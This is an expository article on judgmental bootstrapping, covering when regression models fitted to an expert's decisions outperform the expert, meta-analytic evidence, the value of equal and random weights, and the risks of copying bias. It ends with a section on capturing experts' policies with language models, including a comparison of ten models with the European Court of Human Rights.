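The expert's own judgments have a correlation of Rs with the policy. The formula gives the same value when k/(n−k−2) equals 1, or n = 2k + 2. With more decisions than that, the model follows the expert's policy more closely than the expert does. The threshold is 12 decisions for five cues and 24 for eleven.

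The threshold doesn't depend on the expert's consistency, because erratic decisions make the policy harder to infer but also make the expert easier to outperform. The table shows the fidelity of a model with five cues.

| Decisions | Expert's consistency 0.60 | Expert's consistency 0.80 | Expert's consistency 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
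| 100 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 20 decisions and a consistency of 0.80, the margin of error on a single weight is ±0.34, which is too wide to learn much about the expert's tradeoffs. Yet the model's fidelity is 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the expert.

The difference is even greater when cues are correlated, because correlation makes the individual weights harder to estimate but doesn't affect the threshold, as long as the cues are equally correlated in the new cases. If test scores and grades correlate 0.9, the threshold for the admissions officer who uses them is still six decisions, but distinguishing the officer's weights from equal weights takes about 120.

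The model's fidelity multiplied by G·Re estimates its accuracy in predicting the criterion. This works on average because random errors in the weights don't consistently push the scores towards or away from the criterion. If C is zero, the expert's accuracy is G·Re·Rs, so the model becomes more accurate than the expert at the same 2k + 2 decisions.

If C is positive, the model needs more decisions because it also has to make up for what the expert knows that the model leaves out. The expert with a C of 0.1 has an accuracy of 0.547, and a perfect copy of the policy's weights would have 0.63. To match the expert, the model therefore needs a fidelity of at least 0.547 / 0.63 = 0.87, which takes 16 decisions on five cues instead of 12. After 20 decisions, it would be only about 0.02 more accurate than the expert, a quarter of the 0.083 it could gain with unlimited data.

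These are averages, and one set of decisions may give better weights than another. With five cues and a consistency of 0.80, a model fitted to 12 decisions follows the policy more closely than the expert does about 70 per cent of the time. This is above 50 per cent at the threshold because a few very bad fits bring down the average. With 20 decisions, the model is closer about 94 per cent of the time.

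### When the threshold is wrong

The formula for fidelity is an approximation, and statisticians have more precise ones for how well a fitted regression predicts new cases. *Exact Analysis of Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient in Predictive Regression Models* (Shieh, 2009) compares Browne's 1975 formula with exact values. Applied to an expert's judgments, Browne's formula lowers the threshold, usually by one to three decisions, to 2k + 2 − 1/Rs². The simpler formula for fidelity is slightly pessimistic. For 20 decisions on five cues that explain 60 per cent of the variance, it gives 0.89, compared with about 0.91 from the exact values.

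The distribution of the cues matters more. In simulations with five cues, Sudjianto and Burakov found that cues with many extreme values made the average error larger than the formula gives, by 35 per cent with 12 cases, 20 per cent with 27 and 7 per cent with 95. Errors 35 per cent larger would raise the threshold from 12 decisions to about 14. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that normally distributed cues are almost the easiest to learn from when researchers draw cases at random, so other distributions can make the threshold much higher but hardly any lower.

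A researcher can get a more accurate model by constructing the cases than by drawing them at random. If the cues in the set are exactly uncorrelated and vary as much as they do in real cases, the variance of the model's error is k/n times that of the expert's error. This design saves k + 2 decisions, so 12 balanced cases on five cues give as accurate a model as 19 random ones. It helps only if the expert applies their usual policy to the constructed cases, which the San Diego judges apparently did not do.

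The calculation also assumes that the expert gives numerical ratings. By the earlier estimate, a yes-or-no answer to an ordinary case provides about 41 per cent as much information as a rating when consistency is 0.80. That would raise the threshold for five cues from 12 decisions to roughly 30, and perhaps higher because regressions on so few yes-or-no answers are unstable.

The most important assumption is that the expert's departures from the weighted sum are random. Both experts in the earlier comparison of noise with unmodelled rules had a consistency of 0.80. For Expert B, nearly all the leftover variance was noise, and after about 13 decisions a five-cue model would follow B's policy more closely than B does.

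Expert A followed a stable rule that a weighted sum can't capture. A's own ratings correlate 0.92 with A's full policy, but even a perfectly estimated weighted sum would correlate only 0.87, so no number of decisions would make the model match A's policy better than A's own ratings do. The model could still predict the criterion better than A if the extra rule had little to do with the criterion.

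### Comparing the formula with the clinicians' results

Goldberg's data on 200 patients from one setting allow a test, because he reported both the components of accuracy and the gains from small samples. With 11 cues, the average clinician had a consistency of 0.84, an accuracy of 0.43 and a G·Re of 0.48.

For models built on 50 decisions, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Random error makes up 1 − 0.84² = 0.294 of the variance in the ratings.
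2. The error from the weights has a variance of 0.294 × 11 / 37 = 0.088.
3. Fidelity is 0.84 / √(0.706 + 0.088) = 0.94.
4. The model's accuracy is 0.94 × 0.48 = 0.45, so the gain is 0.02.

| Decisions | Predicted gain | Gain Goldberg found |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 66 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Browne's version gives 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03, which fits about as well. For models built on 86 of all 861 patients, the simpler formula predicts a gain of about 0.02, which matches Goldberg's result.

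The agreement is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding. The calculation takes the clinicians' accuracy and the largest possible gain from the data, so the comparison tests only how much of that gain remains when the model is built from fewer decisions. The gains are also small, and Goldberg rounded them to two decimal places.

If the clinicians had known nothing beyond a weighted sum, the threshold for 11 cues would have been 24 decisions. Their valid nonlinear knowledge raises it to about 32 for these patients, so the models built on 33 decisions were just past it. A model built on 20 decisions has a predicted accuracy of 0.37, 0.06 below the clinicians' own. For the full set of patients, where C was also positive and the weighted sum was less accurate, the threshold is between 45 and 50 decisions.

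### Consistent but wrong

A fitted formula gives the same case the same score every time, but the random errors in the decisions used to fit it have become fixed errors in its weights. A different set of 20 cases would have produced different weights. With five cues and a consistency of 0.80, two models fitted to separate sets of 20 decisions by the same expert would correlate only about 0.82 with each other.

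For such an expert, whose judgments have a standard deviation of 1, the typical random error in one judgment is 0.60. The typical error of a model fitted to 20 decisions is 0.37, so the model is closer to the expert's policy on a single case. But if the expert judged the same case four times without remembering the earlier answers, the average of the four judgments would have a typical error of 0.30. Running the model four times would give the same score each time, so the only way to reduce its error is to fit it to more decisions.

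The two kinds of error also affect different people. An admissions officer's inconsistency can hurt any applicant, but someone who applies to several such officers will probably have better luck with some of them. A model that gives interviews a weight of 0.14 when the officer's true weight is 0.30 will underrate every applicant whose main strength is the interview. An applicant who interviews two standard deviations above average will lose 0.32 points every time. The model may therefore be worse for these applicants than the officer was, even if it is more accurate overall.

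Larger samples reduce these errors in the weights, but they don't correct the expert's own mistakes. Sudjianto and Burakov show this by treating the expert as a teacher and the fitted model as a student. The student's average squared error is the teacher's systematic error plus a part that shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Checking whether the student agrees with the teacher can't reveal the systematic error.

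They tested this on complaints about credit cards, using models to predict whether the company would pay the customer. The teacher was a statistical model fitted to older complaints. One student learned from the teacher's predictions for 64,000 later complaints, and another learned from what the companies had actually done. On new complaints, the first student's decisions were about as costly as the teacher's, while the second student's were 8 per cent less costly than the teacher's. The teacher was a formula, so it had no random lapses for a student to remove. The second student's advantage over the first is less certain, because it depends on one training run for each.

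In the MMPI data, the typical model of a clinician could not exceed an accuracy of 0.31, however many ratings it used, because the clinicians' matching was 0.68. A regression fitted to the diagnoses could approach 0.46. By the same approximation as before, that regression would need only about 30 to 35 diagnosed patients to predict new patients as well as a model fitted to a clinician's ratings of the same patients.

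## How often replacing the expert helps, and when the expert should stay

Models of the ratings made by Goldberg's clinicians were on average 0.03 more accurate than the clinicians themselves, but that result comes from one task with one personality test. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers and found an average gain of 0.09 (0.64 for the models against 0.55 for the people). Their published 2008 version covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly. About four fifths of the 259 tasks were laboratory experiments and most participants were novices, so the 0.09 average is a poor guide to the gain from replacing experts.

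| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average gain from using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.11 |
| People with some training | 29 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.01 |
| Researcher supplied the cue values | 211 | 0.10 |
| People had to work out the cue values | 40 | 0.05 |
| Uncorrelated cues | 106 | 0.11 |
| Highly correlated cues | 25 | 0.04 |
| Laboratory | 208 | 0.10 |
| Field | 48 | 0.06 |

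The gain formula helps explain why experts gain so little. The unmodelled component (C) averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. At the experts' average values, perfect consistency would raise their accuracy by about 0.09, but discarding what they know beyond the weighted sum would lower it by 0.06. For novices, the increase would be 0.14 and the decrease 0.01.

Karelaia and Hogarth also used regression to separate the effects of these conditions. As the formula implies, the gain was larger when the cues predicted the criterion well and the judges were inconsistent. It was smaller when people had to work out the cue values for themselves, even after allowing for the other conditions.

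In 1981, Camerer expected such models to bring a slight gain in almost any realistic task. He therefore argued that people could use them blindly when outcomes are missing or vague, which is when they need them most. The averages for experts suggest that the gain is too small to justify this. The expert and the model would tie if the experts' unmodelled component were 0.23 instead of 0.17, and nobody can measure that component without outcomes.

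### A second meta-analysis

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies that told people how accurate their judgments were, because experts at work rarely get such feedback. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Experts | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
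| Novices | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |

Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the model was more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the individual results they list show 35 gains, 11 losses and 6 differences that round to zero. The high average for psychology depends on one study, in which eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale. Its gains of 0.73 and 0.67 are far larger than any others. Without those two results, the average for psychology falls from 0.14 to about 0.04, and the average for all tasks falls from 0.07 to 0.06.

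The interval for experts is probably too wide, because the gains vary much less across tasks than the chance variation assumed in the calculation. But the average of 0.03 may be too high. It is weighted by the number of people who did each task, so one study of 123 physicians makes up nearly a quarter of the total. If the 32 tasks are weighted equally, the average is about 0.015, close to Karelaia and Hogarth's figure for experts.

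In most of these studies, researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to fit them. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can really test such a model. The difference between a model's performance on old and new cases is small for a laboratory task with three cues and 88 judgments, but it can be large in the field. In three of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann included, people used 19 cues to predict whether each of 40 psychiatric patients would become violent. If the researchers estimated all 19 weights, they had exactly 2k + 2 decisions, where k is the number of cues. At that threshold, a model is on average no better than its expert on new cases.

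Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviewed eleven comparisons of experts with their models. The model was more accurate in eight, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. In five of the eleven, the researchers clearly tested the models on cases not used to build them, and the models did better in all five, though the gain was negligible in one. In one of these five, three experienced interviewers rated job applicants from 120 taped interviews. The employer hired 57 of the applicants, and supervisors assessed them about ten months later. The interviewers' ratings correlated only about 0.06 with those assessments. The models were much more accurate than two of the interviewers and tied with the third.

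### Correcting for measurement error

Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer a much larger estimate of the average gain, 0.23, which corrects for measurement error. If a hospital records diagnoses carelessly, even a perfect prediction of patients' conditions won't correlate perfectly with the records, so the observed correlation understates the prediction's accuracy. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If two clinics' diagnoses of the same patients correlate 0.80, the correction raises an observed accuracy of 0.42 to 0.42 / √0.80, or about 0.47.

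Errors in the criterion reduce the accuracy of the expert and the model by the same proportion, so correcting for them would raise a gain of 0.07 only to about 0.08. Most of the increase to 0.23 probably comes from correcting the values before calculating the model's accuracy. Kaufmann and Wittmann took corrected values of matching, predictability and achievement from the earlier meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues, then multiplied matching by predictability to get the model's accuracy.

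Suppose that matching and predictability are both 0.70 and the expert's accuracy is 0.42. The model's accuracy is then 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, a gain of 0.07 over the expert. If the correction raises all three correlations by a fifth, the model's accuracy becomes 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71 and the expert's becomes 0.50. The gain nearly triples, to 0.20, because the model's accuracy is the product of two corrected correlations, while the expert's is corrected only once.

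Some of the corrected figures are also implausible. The correction raises the gain in medicine from 0.01 to 0.35. It also gives a gain of 0.35 for medical novices, although none of the underlying medical studies tested novices. The overall corrected gain of 0.23 is higher than the gains for both experts (0.22) and novices (0.17), although an average of the two groups would fall between them. Kaufmann and Wittmann caution that the corrected and uncorrected estimates come from different sets of studies. The uncorrected gains, 0.07 overall and less for experts, are safer guides to how much an organisation would benefit from switching to a model.

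### Whether the expert's weights matter

A model can be more accurate than its expert without learning anything useful about the expert's tradeoffs. Dawes found an example in his own department's admissions. Faculty at the University of Oregon had rated 111 psychology graduate students two to five years after they arrived. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only 0.19 with these later ratings. Dawes then standardized three cues (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) and added them with equal weights. The totals correlated 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings.

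The evidence against the committee is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 students. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The data also include only accepted students, whose ratings would have varied less than those of all applicants, and this tends to lower the correlation.

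In 1971 Dawes agreed with Goldberg that a model works because it extracts the judge's sound policy. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, withdrew this explanation after a research assistant tried weights that were random except for their signs. He wrote that the results "surprised hell out of me". Dawes and Corrigan's 1974 comparison covered five tasks, three of which are shown in the table.

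| Average accuracy | Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | The same grades, judged by Oregon students | Oregon admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Models of the judges | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

In the other two tasks, the MMPI diagnoses and the ellipses, models of the judges were slightly more accurate than random weights. Equal weights were more accurate than models of the judges in all five tasks.

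Random weights work because weighted sums of the same cues tend to correlate highly when their weights have the same signs. If one sum counts the first of two cues double and another counts the second double, the sums imply opposite tradeoffs, yet they correlate 0.80 when the cues are uncorrelated and 0.93 when the cues correlate 0.5. Equal weights do better than the typical random set because they are in effect the average of all the random sets, and averaging largely cancels the errors in individual weights.

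A single well-chosen cue can match or beat most experts. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. The officers classified 74 per cent of the companies correctly, and models of their judgments 72 per cent. Goldberg reanalysed the data after transforming the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72 per cent of the officers were less accurate than their models. Dawes pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the companies correctly. Only nine officers did better than that, although Dawes may have picked this ratio because it did well on these companies.

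### Random weights against professional assessors

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with psychologists who assessed candidates for management jobs. The psychologists used interviews, group discussions, work simulations and tests to rate each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The study measured accuracy against supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' job performance.

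Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven ratings, using random weights between 0 and 0.5. They ran one version in which every candidate got the same weights and another in which each candidate got a new random set, 10,000 times each.

| Correlation with job performance | Financial company | Food retailer, 1980–88 | Food retailer, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
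| Random weights, the same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Runs in which the same random weights for everyone beat the assessors | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At the financial company, the average difference from the assessors was only 0.01, so the 77 per cent mostly reflects tiny wins. The differences at the food retailer were substantial. The assessors may have had information beyond the seven ratings, such as candidates' CVs and detailed test results, but any advantage this gave them was too small to make up the difference.

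The random weights didn't reflect anyone's tradeoffs. They worked because the same weights applied to every candidate and all seven qualities counted in a candidate's favour. Changing the weights for each candidate roughly halved the accuracy, even though every quality still counted in the candidate's favour. This was a severe form of inconsistency, since one candidate could score higher than an equally good one by getting larger weights. The assessors may also have been more consistent than their ratings suggest. Each company used 23 to 30 assessors, and Yu and Kuncel had to pool their ratings, so assessors who consistently followed different policies would look inconsistent as a group.

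These results mean that a model's higher accuracy is no evidence that it has captured the expert's weights. To show that the weights help, a researcher has to compare the model with one that uses equal weights. Camerer made this comparison but did not give general conditions for when either model would be better.

The weights matter more when many of the cues are useless. If only one of five uncorrelated cues predicts the criterion, equal weights are only 45 per cent as accurate as that cue alone, and an expert who knows which cue it is can do much better. The weights also matter when the aim is to decide unusual cases as the expert would.

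### Broken legs and needless overrides

The classic argument for keeping the expert comes from Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this evening, but someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Facts like this are too rare to include in a model, and they can outweigh everything else known about the person. An expert can recognise that such a fact matters without having seen it before.

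Yu and Kuncel accept that such facts exist, but argue that experts think they have found them too often. Because a warning sign makes a compelling story, an expert may rely on it in cases where it means little and neglect ordinary evidence.

Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 70 per cent of ordinary cases. Reversing it because of a genuine broken leg turns one wrong answer into a right one. Reversing it in an ordinary case for no good reason cuts the chance of a right answer from 70 to 30 per cent, an average loss of 0.4 right answers. Three needless reversals therefore lose more right answers than one broken leg gains. Needless reversals do less harm when the expert is good at spotting doubtful cases. If the formula is right only 55 per cent of the time in the cases the expert reverses, each needless reversal loses 0.1 right answers on average, so ten of them would cancel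 out the gain from one broken leg.

In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict whether judges would release each defendant, using only information from the file. This "predicted judge" made better decisions than the real judges, even though the real judges had seen the defendants in court and could have noticed decisive facts missing from the file. The researchers concluded that whatever made the judges depart from their predicted decisions, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise.

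Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied largely on differences between judges. They started with the defendants released by lenient judges, whose behaviour after release was known, and examined which of them a model would have jailed. The predicted judge learned from many judges' decisions, so it averaged out differences between judges as well as each judge's own lapses. A model of one judge lacks that advantage, so the study doesn't show that such a model, built from a few dozen decisions, would do as well.

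People may also reject a formula for mistakes they would forgive in an expert. Dawes describes a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for MMPI profiles because it made obvious errors. The hospital apparently didn't check whether its clinicians made fewer errors, which was the relevant question. Dawes knew of no clinician who had been more accurate than the formula.

### Cues that only the expert can see

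Experts are often better at noticing information than at combining it. Hillel Einhorn had three pathologists examine biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rate nine features of each slide, and then judge how severe the disease was overall. The overall judgments had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the feature ratings predicted survival when Einhorn combined them by regression.

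A model of the pathologists' overall judgments would have been useless, because it would have reproduced a policy with no validity. The hospital would still need the pathologists to read the slides, because the regression depended on their ratings. Yu and Kuncel's random weights also depended on the assessors' seven ratings.

A model lacks any information that the expert notices but the researchers don't record. In Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks with more than three cues, people who worked out the cue values themselves had an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for people who were given the values. The tasks differed in other ways, but the unmodelled component was also larger when people worked out the values, which suggests they were using valid information that the models lacked.

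That could explain the one case in Armstrong's review where the models lost to the experts. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated 26,197 conscripts on six qualities and then judged how likely each was to succeed. Their overall judgments correlated 0.230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records, and models of those judgments correlated 0.216. Under the lens model equation, if a policy has any validity, an expert can beat a model of it only if the unmodelled component is positive. The interviewers must therefore have known something useful that the weighted sum of their six ratings left out. Armstrong suggests instead that the models lost because they consistently applied a mistaken rule that favoured independent people, but the interviewers followed that rule too.

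### When conditions change

A fitted model keeps applying the same weights after conditions change. If schools start giving higher grades for the same work, a model with a fixed pass mark will admit more applicants even though they are no better than before. An admissions officer would probably notice the problem. Armstrong recommends using a model only while conditions stay much the same, and overriding or rebuilding it when an important factor outside the model changes. He adds that, as of 2001, no researcher had found this to be a serious problem in practice.

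An expert can also help prepare for a change before it happens. If the price of a product has never changed, sales records can't show how customers would react to an increase. An expert can judge hypothetical cases with different prices, and the researcher can fit a model to those judgments. But the model captures the expert's beliefs about prices, so its weights will be wrong if those beliefs are wrong.

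### Mistakes and prejudices the model copies

Consistency helps only if the policy is sound. In 1917 H. D. Hughes asked experienced judges to rate 500 ears of seed corn. A model of a typical judge reproduced the ratings closely, but its scores correlated only weakly with yield. The judges agreed well with each other, but they all gave too much weight to ear length, so averaging their ratings would not have corrected the mistake.

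Psychiatrists have made similar mistakes. When 15 psychiatrists judged which of 40 patients would become violent in hospital, their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious the patients were, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03). A model of the psychiatrists would have rated suspicious patients as more likely to become violent.

Removing experts' inconsistency makes the results worse if their policy is backwards rather than just weak. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising findings. Researchers with such findings benefit when reviewers are inconsistent, because some of their papers then get accepted.

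A model can reproduce an expert's prejudice against a group even when it omits group membership. Suppose an admissions officer takes one point off the score of every minority applicant. The researcher leaves minority status out of the model but includes each applicant's school. At one school 60 per cent of the applicants belong to the minority, and at the others 10 per cent do. If nothing else differs, the model will score everyone from that school half a point lower than applicants from the other schools (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5). This penalty is smaller than the officer's, but it also applies to applicants from that school who aren't in the minority. Fitting the model to more of the officer's decisions would only make the estimate of this penalty more precise.

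A penalty like this is easier to find in a fitted model than in an officer's separate decisions. The researcher can see the weight on the school, ask the officer to justify it, and test what happens without it. But setting that weight to zero is not enough if other cues, such as a home address, also indicate minority status.

If outcomes are available, a model fitted to them avoids copying the experts' mistakes about what predicts those outcomes. In the New York data, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model trained on defendants' behaviour could reduce crime by people awaiting trial by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people. Outcomes can also reflect prejudice. If supervisors underrate one group of employees, a model that accurately predicts the supervisors' ratings will underrate that group too.

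### Replacing, advising or averaging

An organisation deciding what to do with a captured policy can work through these questions:

1. Are there enough recorded outcomes? Dawes suggests at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before regression weights predict better than equal ones. With that many, fit the model to the outcomes and have the expert choose and rate the cues.
2. If there are fewer outcomes, does the model of the expert predict them better than equal weights? If not, or if there are no outcomes at all, equal weights are the better default for prediction, provided that people agree on which cues matter and in which direction. Keep the expert's weights if they express a choice about values, such as how much a professor's pay should depend on teaching.
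3. Can someone else record the cues? If not, the expert should keep rating them, and the formula should do the adding up.
4. Is the expert inconsistent, with no sign of a stable rule that the weighted sum misses? If the cases are also routine and numerous, the model can replace the expert's overall judgment.
5. Does the expert know something valid that the model leaves out? If so, try averaging the two scores in standard units. With the average figures for Karelaia and Hogarth's experts, judgments have an accuracy of 0.49, the model 0.51 and the average of the two 0.52. For novices, the figures are 0.56, 0.67 and 0.65, so the model is better alone.
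6. Could several experts judge every case? If so, use the average of their ratings, which in Goldberg's data was more accurate than a model of it.
7. Are most cases clear? The model can screen them and leave the rest to the expert. A model of the Oregon admissions committee scored 384 applicants, and the committee had admitted nobody from the bottom 55 per cent.
8. Could a rare fact outweigh all the cues? Let the expert override the model for reasons agreed in advance, such as a drug allergy. Record each override and what the model would have done, and where outcomes can be observed, check later which was right.
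9. Have the cues, the applicants or the aims changed since the expert judged the cases? If so, collect new judgments before relying on the model again.

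## Capturing an expert's policy with a language model

A regression needs a table with a few cues for each case, but most real case files are text. A large language model, a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and can follow written instructions, can read the files directly. Researchers have used these models to capture a policy in three ways. The first is to have a model turn each file into cues and then fit a regression to them. The second is to put some of the expert's decisions in the prompt, the text the model receives, and ask it for the next decision. The third is to train the model further on a large collection of past decisions.

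### Turning case files into cues

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used a language model to extract facts from 10,306 French appeal cases about where children should live after their parents separate. Standard machine-learning methods then predicted whether each of 18,937 rulings favoured the mother, the father or shared residence. Models fitted to one judge's rulings did better than a model fitted to many judges' rulings. The best single-judge model had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 92.85 per cent. The pooled model scored 82.63 per cent, although it was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings.

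The gap probably overstates what judges' personal policies add. The top score is the best of several, and a judge who nearly always chooses the mother is easy to predict. Judges also write their rulings to justify the outcome, so facts extracted from a ruling may reveal that outcome.

In this approach, the weights are still estimated by regression, so it needs as many decisions as before. The language model makes it easy to code hundreds of old files, but its reading errors shrink the estimated weights. If it records a yes-or-no fact wrongly in one file out of ten, and the fact is true in half the cases, the fact will appear to have only 80 per cent of its real effect.

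A language model can also suggest which cues to use. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a questionnaire of about 100 questions, each with three or four possible answers, and asked what distinguished the answers. It proposed 20 features, such as how humorous an answer was. A smaller model scored every answer on each feature, and the researchers fitted 20 weights to each user's choices. Weights fitted to only 16 choices still predicted well. A small language model given all of a user's training choices in its prompt was about as accurate as guessing. GPT-4o made the choices for fictional users, so real people may be harder to predict. Sixteen choices also can't determine 20 separate weights, even if the resulting scores predict well.

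### Putting the expert's decisions in the prompt

A regression has to be fitted to some of an expert's decisions before it can predict others. A language model can make a prediction without any of them, because it has already learned in training, for instance, that a serious charge usually means higher bail. The expert's decisions in the prompt then have to correct any errors in what the model would otherwise predict.

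In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), models predicted how individual learners would rate feedback on their work. When the models were given only a profile of the learner, their predictions often correlated about 0.1 with the real ratings. Adding the learner's ratings on six other questions improved the predictions substantially.

*P-GenRM* (2026) varied the number of examples. Its model saw one to four of a user's earlier choices, then predicted which of two chatbot answers the user would prefer.

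| Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Three choices may be enough to show which kind of user someone is, but they can't reveal that person's tradeoffs. The researchers had already trained the model on other users' choices, which probably accounted for much of its accuracy. Accuracy rose to 74.3 per cent when they also sorted users into 50 typical groups.

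The form of the examples matters too. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) found that a user's reviews of individual items improved predictions more than a general description of the user's preferences. But a language model had written the descriptions, so the result doesn't show how useful people's own descriptions would be.

Longer prompts don't always help. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) tested models on the choices of laboratory animals. With more than 1,000 earlier trials in the prompt, a language model predicted 86.2 per cent of choices, compared with 82.2 per cent for a specialist statistical model. On a second dataset, which involved more complex learning, extra trials hardly improved the language model's predictions, and it did much worse than the specialist model.

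This method doesn't produce weights, even when its predictions are good. To estimate them, a researcher can have the language model judge several hundred constructed cases and fit a regression to its answers. Fatigue doesn't limit the number of cases, as it would with an expert, but the weights describe the model's policy, which mixes the expert's policy with the one the model had before it was given the expert's decisions. Adding more constructed cases makes the estimates more precise but doesn't bring the model's policy closer to the expert's.

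### How much the starting knowledge is worth

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured a language model's starting knowledge by the number of real observations it can replace. They first measured the model's average error in predicting an outcome from a description of a person. They then trained an ordinary machine-learning method on larger and larger samples. The "equivalent sample size" is the smallest sample size at which this method's error matched the language model's.

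For people in a large American household survey, the equivalent sample size was about 20 for hourly wages and 600 for homeownership. These figures depend on the comparison method, since a simple regression might need fewer observations than a flexible one. They also concern people in general, but a researcher could do the same calculation for one expert. With five cues, a language model whose starting knowledge was equivalent to more than 12 of the expert's ratings would already follow the expert's policy more closely than the expert's own ratings do.

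The starting weights can also have the wrong sign. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied the lens model equation to language models that judged who had written 300 short chat messages. A weighted sum of the cues predicted authorship moderately well (Re = 0.56), but most of the models given further training after their initial training on text used the cues backwards. For four of these models, matching with the criterion was between −0.49 and −0.61. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity had matching of 0.69 to 0.78, so the models contained the information but didn't use it correctly in their answers.

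### Ten models and the European Court of Human Rights

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used policy capturing to compare language models with the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case as 45 yes-or-no facts about matters such as delay and access to a lawyer. Ten language models then decided the cases from these facts.

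The researchers fitted the same kind of logistic regression to the court's decisions and to each model's, which gave one list of weights for the court and one for every model. They compared the lists by cosine similarity:

cosine = (sum of the products of matching weights) / (length of one list × length of the other)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite. It ignores the overall size of the weights, which helps because some models favour one option much more strongly than others do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that one model's preference scores varied about five times as much as another's.

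Cosine similarity measures how closely two policies' tradeoffs match, not whether the policies lead to the same decisions. Reversing the admissions officer's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a policy whose cosine similarity with the original is only 0.47. But if the two cues correlate 0.9, the scores the two policies give applicants correlate 0.96.

Without guidance, the ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. Three were above 0.8, and four were close to zero or negative. The differences didn't follow the models' prices or general benchmark results. Because the court's own weights are estimates, even a perfect copy of its policy would score below 1. A rough calculation puts that score around 0.9, so the best models were close to the highest score they could get.

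Weller and Barkett then added the court's weights to the prompt, describing each fact as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, and the increase was statistically significant for three.

| Model | No guidance | Court's weights stated | Significant increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 | Yes |
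| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | No |

They also told each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct the differences. This helped Claude Haiku 4.5 about as much as stating the weights, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to about 0.50. Across all models and conditions, similarity correlated 0.85 with the share of decisions that matched the court's.

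The researchers had to estimate the court's weights by regression before they could state them, and that regression could have been used to decide the cases by itself. The language models in this experiment saw only the coded facts, so they had no extra information. They would be more useful if they could read the full file and pick up information that the 45 facts left out.

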